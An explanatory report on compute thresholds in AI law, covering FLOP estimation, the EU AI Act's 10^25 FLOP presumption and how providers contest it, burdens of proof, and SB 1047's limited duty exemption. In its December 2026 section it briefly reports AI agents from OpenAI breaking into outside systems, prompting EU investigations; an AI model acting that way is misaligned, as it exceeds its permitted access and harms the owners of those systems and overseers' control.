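# Rebuttable presumptions and exemptions for AI models above compute thresholds

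## What is a compute threshold, and why let a model above it out?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats an AI model differently. Training computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The best-known threshold in force is the EU AI Act's, at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market) shows otherwise. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as did US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

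Some of these laws and bills include an off-ramp, a legal way to remove or reduce the duties that apply to a model above the threshold. Off-ramps exist because compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, so any FLOP threshold will cover some models that pose no unusual danger.

In the EU, the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The spring 2024 drafts of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model, keep the ability to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, certify compliance every year and report safety incidents.

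The EU duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

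### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. The training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs the model forward to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the standard estimate:

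training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The second case resembles Meta's Llama-3 70B, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identifies as just under 10^25 FLOP.

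The formula leaves out some of the work, but the omission is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. A larger adjustment applies to the many recent models that are "mixtures of experts". These use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those active parameters enter the formula. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to just 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

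A second method estimates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. That fraction is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak, a cluster this size would pass the EU threshold in about 18 days.

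The two methods rarely agree exactly. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This matters little for a model far above the threshold, but the 120-billion-parameter model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by one method, could fall below the threshold at about 7.7 × 10^24 by the other.

Which computation to count is also open to dispute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act (a recital is an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles) includes all activities meant to improve a model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pre-training is the long first run on general text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting pre-training alone, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. That advice is now out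 of date, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute budget for its reasoning model R1 on later training. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly updates the released model's parameters. They would exclude the compute used to produce reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests counting it. A provider near the threshold can therefore dispute whether its model crossed it, which is a separate question from whether a model above the threshold is dangerous.

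### Why lawmakers use compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied early. Large training runs are expensive, so companies plan them in detail and can estimate the compute before training starts. A regulator can then hear of the model before anyone uses it, while test scores and user numbers come only later. Outsiders can also check the compute figure to some extent, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model's design or training data.

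Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, at optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares most universities and small firms, at least at first. But computing gets cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar roughly every two years for the relevant chips.

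Scaling laws link compute to capability. As developers use more compute in pre-training, a model's error in predicting the next token falls in a regular way, and models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. This also makes the threshold fairly hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute but keeps the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might get under a limit on a particular test score without changing much else about the model.

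Regulators in other fields use similar screens. Heim and Koessler pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators use that threshold to decide which platforms to examine, though crossing it does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute thresholds the same way, as an "initial filter" followed by closer evaluation to determine what safety measures a model needs. They added that developers should be able to drop precautions that later turn out to be unnecessary, which is essentially the argument for an off-ramp.

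### Where compute misleads

Compute is only loosely linked to risk. More compute usually means lower prediction error, lower error usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk. But some abilities appear suddenly or even get worse for a while as models are scaled up, and risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favoured thresholds but still called compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

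The first two links have weakened since they wrote. Erben and colleagues explain that developers now get large gains from training after the main run, from text that other models generate, and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which adds nothing to training compute. In experiments they cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Size still matters, because small models still seemed to lack the broad flexibility of large ones. But the result means that total compute is a poor guide to any single skill, and a regulator may be worried about a single skill, in biology or hacking for instance.

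They concluded in 2025 that compute was still the best proxy available before deployment, mainly because the alternatives did worse on timing and ease of measurement. Outside experts wrote the study, which does not represent the European Commission's position. Lennart Heim co-wrote both it and the 2024 paper, so the two are not fully independent. The Commission takes a similar view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and the most suitable approach for now. That view concerns a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps the Commission decide whether a model is general-purpose.

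A compute threshold can cover models without good reason and miss capable ones, as two invented examples show. Suppose a telecoms company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of duplicated web pages and bad machine translations. That takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold, but it performs no better than free models a tenth of its size. Now suppose a laboratory trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of carefully chosen text and code, uses a little more compute to teach it to reason from a stronger model's worked solutions, and lets it reason at length before answering. Its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, but it is as good as the best models on the market at finding security holes in software.

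The AI Act has a separate remedy for each error. The Commission can designate a model like the laboratory's as posing systemic risk even though it is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this power to answer the researcher Sara Hooker, who objected in 2024 that small models often outperform large ones. For a model like the telecoms company's, the remedy is an off-ramp. The telecoms company knows its own model well and has every reason to bring its case. The laboratory has no such reason, so the Commission must find its model without that help.

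Over-inclusion also grows over time, even if nobody trains a model badly. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what "the most advanced" general-purpose models have shown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26, some twenty times as much, while the threshold did not change. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, most of which cannot be among the most advanced of their day.

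Models behind the frontier are not necessarily safe. Training methods improve, so training with 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and a model can fall far behind the leaders and still be able to do more harm than any model that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold. One of the main disputes about how to design an off-ramp is whether it should depend on a model being behind the frontier or on whether the model is dangerous.

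There is also a case against having off-ramps at all. A threshold is useful because applying it requires no judgement. The developer multiplies three numbers and compares the result with the threshold. An off-ramp brings back judgement, with its cost and delay, for the models the threshold was meant to single out for checking. The reply is that without an off-ramp, a law must either burden many harmless models or set its threshold so high that it misses dangerous ones. How well an off-ramp works depends largely on who has to show what, and the law already has terms for describing this.

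### Presumptions, burdens and standards

Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996) defines a presumption as a conclusion about an uncertain fact that the law requires someone to draw from a known one. In the AI Act, the known fact is that the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the presumed fact is that it has high-impact capabilities. If a presumption is conclusive, no evidence can displace it, so the telecoms company could argue only that it had miscounted its FLOP. A rebuttable presumption would also let the company accept the count and dispute the capabilities.

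Rebuttable presumptions vary in how hard they are to rebut. In *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, the legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor give an example from Italian tax law, which presumes that a sale of real estate between spouses is really a gift and so taxes it more heavily. If John signs a contract to sell a house to his wife Mary, the tax office need prove nothing more. But if John produces a cheque from Mary for the full price, the presumption no longer applies, and the tax office needs its own evidence that the sale was a gift, for instance that John gave the money back. Other presumptions hold unless the person contesting them convinces the decision-maker that the presumed fact is false. Prakken and Sartor regard the choice between these versions as a matter of legal policy, which logic cannot settle. In *Effectively Irrebuttable Presumptions*, a study of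 US immigration proceedings, Lieu (2024) describes some presumptions as rebuttable "in name only", because the person contesting them has no real chance of success.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. This is the core of the Black's Law Dictionary definition, which the New York Courts reproduce in *What is burden of proof?* The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the question to be worth deciding, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides it. The standard of proof is how thoroughly that person must be convinced. In common-law countries, the standard in civil cases is usually the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, and in criminal cases it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard for the burden of production is far lower, sometimes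 no more than a "scintilla" of evidence.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the court can fall on the same party or on different parties, and this can decide a case. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor compare two defendants. The first tries to escape a contract by claiming she was insane when she agreed to it. She must produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court that it is more likely than not, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The second is on trial for murder and claims self-defence. He too must produce some evidence, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence, so he is acquitted if the evidence is evenly balanced.

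The same holds for AI models. Suppose the telecoms company submits weak test scores, the regulator runs its own tests, and the results are mixed. If the company carries the burden of persuasion, the extra duties still apply to its model. If it carries only the burden of production, the regulator must then prove that the model has high-impact capabilities, which mixed results won't do. Mixed results are likely, because a poor score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did too little to bring it out. Raising the standard of proof the company must meet would make its position even harder, since it could lose even if the evidence favored it.

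Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical burden", which no law assigns. It falls on whichever side would probably lose if no more evidence were presented, and it can shift between the sides many times. A company that has met its formal burden may still be wise to run more tests after the regulator publishes bad results.

### Four kinds of off-ramp

A regulator considers rebuttals one model at a time. The provider accepts that its model is over the threshold but submits evidence that the usual conclusion is wrong in this case, and the regulator decides. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act create such a procedure, with the Commission making the decision. The advantage is that someone other than the provider weighs the evidence. But the procedure takes up the time of scarce expert staff and is hard to use early. Erben and colleagues note that a provider who must notify the Commission before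 training begins has no finished model to test, and may have to argue from comparisons with existing ones.

Under a self-declared exemption, a developer examines its own model, or its plans for one, and is released from most of the duties if it concludes that the model meets the legal test. No official has to agree first. SB 1047's limited duty exemption was the most developed example. This route is quick and costs the state little, but any mistake takes effect at once and lasts until somebody notices it. What the developer must put in writing and the penalty for being wrong therefore matter a lot.

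Lawmakers can also exclude a whole category of models in advance, so that any model in the category is exempt without anyone assessing how dangerous it is. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and models that can do only a narrow range of tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, a weather model would stay outside the systemic-risk rules however much compute was used to train it. Providers of open-source models can avoid some of the Act's documentation duties, but not once a model counts as having systemic risk, so open-sourcing a model above the threshold does not exempt it.

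Finally, the authorities can change the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under power given to it by the legislature. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. A new threshold applies to everyone, and no provider has to prove anything about its own model. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, for example, the presumption would no longer cover the telecoms company's model or any other model between the two thresholds. If one of those models was efficiently trained and highly capable, the Commission would have to find and designate it individually.

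## How does a provider contest systemic-risk classification under the EU AI Act?

A provider contests classification by sending the European Commission its arguments with the notification that its model has crossed, or will cross, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 51 of the AI Act contains the classification rules and Article 52 the procedure, and the Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages give the current wording. Section 2.3 of the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides most of the working detail. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

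### Notifying the Commission

A general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)) or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model (Article 51(1)(b)). The 10^25 presumption works through Article 51(1)(a), so the provider has the extra duties as soon as the model meets the condition in that article, without an official decision.

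The provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from the day the model meets the requirement or the day the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider must track its compute during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold.

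Suppose the telecoms company settles the plans for its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model on 1 March. It must notify by 15 March, quite possibly before training begins. A second company plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, which is below the threshold. A year later, it decides to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to teach the finished model to reason. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify at that point. It cannot treat the improved version as a new model with its own count, because the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model.

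The notification can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Recital 112, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and start talking to their providers. It matters most for models that a provider plans to release as open source, since compliance may be harder to secure once anyone can download the model.

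### Filing arguments before there is a model

Under Article 52(2), the provider may present "with its notification" "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Article 52 mentions no other occasion for presenting these arguments.

At that point there may be no model to test, so the European Commission asks for what the provider knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities. This can include benchmark scores forecast from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture and size, the training data and how the provider cleaned it, the training methods, the tools the model will use and how much text it will be able to take in at once.

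A company that plans a modest model, with an old design and a narrow mix of data, can forecast its limits in advance, but hardly any company plans a bad model. The telecoms company probably expected its 400-billion-parameter model to be good and learned otherwise only from test results that came in months after the notification deadline. The company that crossed the threshold late, through extra training, is better placed because it has a working model to measure when it notifies.

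The European Commission's *Recital 111* page acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once businesses have started working with it. Yet Article 52 ties the provider's arguments to the earliest point in the process. In practice, the provider may get to add evidence while the Commission is still considering the case, particularly if the Commission is about to reject its arguments and has to hear it first. Article 52 does not guarantee a hearing for results that arrive after a rejection.

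### The capability argument

The presumption that Article 52(2) helps to rebut concerns a model's capabilities, but the provider has to disprove systemic risk. Taken literally, Article 52(2) covers a provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and so has high-impact capabilities, but for some special reason poses no systemic risk. The Commission reads it more generously, and also lets a provider argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

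This wider reading rests on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model without such capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk under the Act, however much harm it might do. The provider must produce evidence that its model lacks these capabilities, and the Commission then assesses whether the provider's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question.

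The capability argument depends on how the model compares with others. The European Commission says it will consider whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level. It will look at actual or forecast benchmark results and at how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The telecoms company's model exceeds it by only 20%, which helps its case. A model trained with as much compute as Grok-3, about 46 times the threshold, would need very unusual evidence.

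It is less clear how close a model must be to the most advanced ones to count as having high-impact capabilities. On a strict reading, it must equal the best models. Most models above the threshold do not, so most of their providers could rebut the presumption. That is hard to reconcile with the word "exceptionally", since Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models are probably above the threshold. The Commission could keep successful rebuttals rare by counting many models as "most advanced", but then the phrase would lose much of its meaning. Raising the threshold would ease the conflict. Until the Commission does that or publishes a decision, a provider with a mid-ranking model cannot tell how good its chances are.

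The comparison also means that the provider does not have to show its model is safe. A model could be two years behind the leading models and still help an amateur break into company networks. Its provider could truthfully argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission might have to accept the argument. The Commission might also be unable to designate the model individually, because Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and an older model with few users might have neither.

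The guidelines give the Commission some room to consider danger as well as relative capability. It expects the level that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", so it could decline to raise that level past the point where serious danger begins. The definition weakens the case for doing so, since it compares models with other models and does not mention harm. There is a dispute over whether an off-ramp should depend on a model being behind the frontier or on it being harmless. Under the capability argument, it clearly depends on the model being behind the frontier.

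### The no-risk argument

A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission accepts in principle that such models may exist, since it writes that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks, but it gives no example.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) suggests what the provider would have to show. A systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products and services that other companies build on the model. A provider could try to show that one of these elements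 is missing, but it would have to do so for every kind of risk on the list. For example, a highly capable model with no knowledge of pathogens may still be good at finding security holes or impersonating people.

Article 51(1)(a) is a further obstacle to the no-risk argument because it places a model in the systemic-risk category if the model has high-impact capabilities, with no separate test of risk. The better view is still that Article 52(2) creates a real but very narrow exception to Article 51. If Article 51 were read so strictly that the no-risk argument could never succeed, Article 52(2) would lose its most literal meaning.

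### Why safeguards do not count

In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission states that arguments that a model poses no systemic risk because of safeguards, whether in place or planned, are "not suitable grounds" for taking it out of the systemic-risk category. Most providers of leading models would rely on such arguments, citing training to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block harmful answers, account monitoring and protection against theft of the model. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. The provider can count its safeguards toward its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

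Much in the Act supports the view that safeguards outside the model do not help rebut the classification. The definition ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and a filter between the model and its users does not change those capabilities. The definition also covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and it is foreseeable that users will get around a filter, that a thief will run the model without it or that the provider will switch it off to save money. Article 52(2) refers to the model's own "specific characteristics", a phrase that does not naturally describe an account-monitoring team.

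Exempting a provider because it has good safeguards would also be circular. The extra duties require the provider to keep its safeguards working, test them and report when they fail, so an exemption would remove any obligation under this part of the Act to maintain the safeguards that justified it.

A provider can still draw on the definition of systemic risk, though. Its passages on reach and foreseeable harm would add nothing if capabilities alone created systemic risk, and both depend partly on how a provider releases and protects its model. Suppose a company offers a leading model only to five research hospitals, on machines with no internet connection. The model reaches very few people, and harm on the scale of the EU market is hard to foresee. The company would call the restricted access a fact about the model's reach, while the Commission could call it a mitigation. Either description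 is possible because the guidelines do not define mitigation.

The case is harder when the provider changes the model itself. A developer might remove all detailed virology from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is a deliberate safety measure, and so a mitigation in ordinary language, but it is also a characteristic of the model, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts it wants from providers. The wording of paragraph 40 would exclude an argument based on this removal because the developer has implemented a mitigation. But the stated reason for paragraph 40 is that the risk remains despite the mitigation, and that reason does not apply to an ability the model never acquired.

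It would make more sense to follow the reason behind paragraph 40 and ask whether the model lacks the dangerous ability and whether someone could easily restore it. Refusal training would then not count, because the knowledge remains in the model and further training can bring it out again. Filtering the training data might count for the risks it addresses. Paragraph 40 fits the Act well as a rule about filters, monitoring and access controls around a capable model. It is less convincing if the Commission applies it to abilities a model lacks, and a provider could ask the EU courts to reject it, since the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation.

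### The decision

The European Commission decides whether to accept the provider's arguments. Under Article 52(3), it must reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that the model poses no systemic risks. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision to respond to. The provider can also see the Commission's file on the case, except for other companies' business secrets and similar confidential material. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

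Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. The European Commission adopted detailed procedural rules in July 2026, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, not rebuttals. In a fine case, a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the computers that run it. A provider contesting classification has no fixed period to answer a draft rejection, and the Commission has no tailored procedure for checking the provider's test scores on the model itself. The Commission can still ask for access, and a provider that wants to win has a reason to agree.

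Article 52 also gives competitors, outside researchers and the public no part in a rebuttal, so nobody argues for keeping the classification. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that should be classified as posing systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require the Commission to consult the panel before accepting a rebuttal. The quality of the decision depends on what the provider submits and how rigorously the AI Office's staff question it.

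### What acceptance and rejection change

Filing arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model has been in the systemic-risk category since it first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it tells the provider.

Suppose the telecoms company's model enters the category on 1 June and the Commission accepts the company's arguments on 1 December. For those six months, the company has the same duties as the makers of the world's most capable models. If it ignores them because it is sure of winning, it breaks the rules, even though it turns out to be right about its model. A provider may sell a model for only a year or two before replacing it, so a slow decision can use up much of the exemption's value. By the time of the decision, the company has also paid for some of the most expensive work, such as the first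 full risk assessment and better security. But if filing suspended the duties, every provider would have a reason to file, however weak its arguments, and the duties would lapse for the most dangerous models while officials reviewed the filings.

Acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind the decision are going to change substantially, or if its information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection. If the telecoms company won partly because its model only answered questions, and it later gave the model tools to browse the web and run code, it would probably have to notify the Commission again. The same would apply if outsiders found that the model could do much more than the company's tests had indicated.

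General progress in AI, by contrast, tends to make an acceptance safer, because a model that was not among the most advanced in 2026 falls further behind as the leading models improve. The condition is less useful for open-source models, because the Commission can reverse its decision but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Designation and reassessment

A provider that successfully contests its model's classification can still see the model reclassified later. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the *Annex XIII* page published by the compliance firm Prighter, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the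 model handles. Recital 111 adds the number of business and private users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A model that avoided classification because it was not among the most advanced could therefore be reclassified if millions of people started using it.

The Commission may also designate a model under Article 52(1), and fine its provider, if the provider fails to notify the Commission as required. The provider's duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, whereas a designation under Article 52(4) creates duties only from the day the provider learns of it.

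A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

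Under Article 52(5), a provider can request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A provider has no express right to request it if its model was classified under the 10^25 FLOP presumption or if the Commission designated the model because the provider failed to notify.

| How the model entered the category | When the duties begin | Express route to a later review |
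|---|---|---|
| Presumption, with no arguments filed or with arguments the Commission rejected | When the model meets the condition | None |
| Designation under Article 52(1), after the provider failed to notify | When the model meets the condition | None |
| Designation under Article 52(4), on the Annex XIII criteria | When the provider learns of the decision | Request after six months, which the provider can repeat |

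Oddly, providers have less opportunity to contest the presumption, which rests on training compute alone, than a designation under Article 52(4), which the Commission makes after assessing the particular model. A provider can contest the presumption only once, often before the model exists, but can request reassessment of a designation every six months.

The omission matters because the standard for systemic risk changes over time. In its Q&A on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A model that was among the best in August 2025 may be ordinary by 2028, but the compute used to train it never decreases. Its provider could not start over by updating it, since the Commission treats an updated model as the same model.

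The transitional rules could lead to very different outcomes for equally capable models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For example, two such models might have been released in July and September 2025. The provider of the September model had to notify the Commission at once, when the model was close to the frontier, and had few grounds for contesting its classification. If the provider of the July model first notifies in the summer of 2027, the Commission will compare a two-year-old model with the best models of 2027, and the provider may well succeed in contesting its classification.

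A provider in this position could argue that Article 51(1)(a) covers only a model that currently "has" high-impact capabilities, so a model leaves the category once it falls far enough behind the most advanced models. That is a fair reading, but the presumption still applies to the model, and Article 52 names no procedure for showing that the presumption no longer holds. The provider could also write to the Commission, which can review its own decisions even where no article requires it to, or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. If the Commission has rejected its arguments, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, as any recipient of an EU institution's decision can. But it has only about two months to do so, and the court would assess whether the decision was lawful when the Commission made it, so it would not help that the model fell behind later.

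The omission may be deliberate, since Recital 111, like Article 52(5), mentions reassessment only for designated models. Lawmakers may have expected the Commission to raise the threshold often enough to release older models. They may also have worried that older models can still be dangerous, but the Commission could consider that danger when deciding on a request. Neither point explains why providers of models designated by the Commission should be able to request reassessment while providers of models covered by the presumption should not. The only reassessment requests listed on the Commission's page about filing documents are those under Article 52(5).

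### The position in December 2026

The procedure is still the one lawmakers adopted in 2024, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change Articles 51 and 52. The Commission's pages for the two articles show the law as of 27 July 2026 with new or amended passages marked, and there are none in either article. The criteria for designation may also stay general for some time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document in which the Commission had lowered the priority of rules on those criteria for the year.

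Before August 2026 the Commission could not fine a provider for neglecting these duties, so a provider that doubted its model's classification had less reason to contest it. According to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an article from the digital-policy project CADE, the AI Office worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and planned to use formal powers where those were not enough.

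The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. More than 30 providers received one, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, but the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models count as systemic-risk models.

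The Commission has since spoken more sharply. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside systems, Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

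The Act excludes research and prototyping before release, so it is unclear how far it covers a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Yet a provider must notify the Commission before training ends, and the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with pre-training. If the courts decided that the duties begin only at release, a provider that notified early could receive a decision on its rebuttal before the duties applied. The rule that filing a rebuttal does not suspend those duties would then burden it much less.

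Staffing will limit how quickly the Commission can answer rebuttals. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Its experts are needed for investigations of the largest AI companies as well as for any rebuttals.

As of early December 2026, no decision accepting or rejecting a rebuttal appears to be public. The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date does not appear to be public either. Article 52(6) sets no date for the list and allows the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It may be that no provider has tried to rebut the classification, that some have tried and failed, or that the Commission has accepted some rebuttals without announcing it. A list would help distinguish these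 possibilities, because anyone could compare it with public estimates of which models are above 10^25 FLOP and ask why a model was missing.

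## How did the limited duty exemption in SB 1047 work, and why was it removed?

SB 1047's limited duty exemption would have let a developer decide for itself that its model was not dangerous, file a certificate with the state of California and avoid most of the bill's duties, whereas a provider in the EU must persuade the European Commission. Senator Scott Wiener included a version of the exemption when he introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. An Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, three months before the governor vetoed the bill.

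Nobody ever used the exemption, and nobody would have needed it in 2024. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the compute used to train the most advanced models of the day, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The dispute over the exemption was therefore about the wording of the drafts and predictions of how developers would behave. The 16 April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows the mechanism most fully.

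### Covered models and hazardous capabilities

Only a "covered model" needed an exemption. Under the April draft, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered models that reached this performance with less compute through more efficient training. The telecoms company's weak model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have met neither test.

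To qualify for the exemption, a covered model had to lack any "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable one of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be criminal if a human did it
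- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. A model would not count as hazardous merely because it could recite a chemistry textbook, since anyone can read the textbook.

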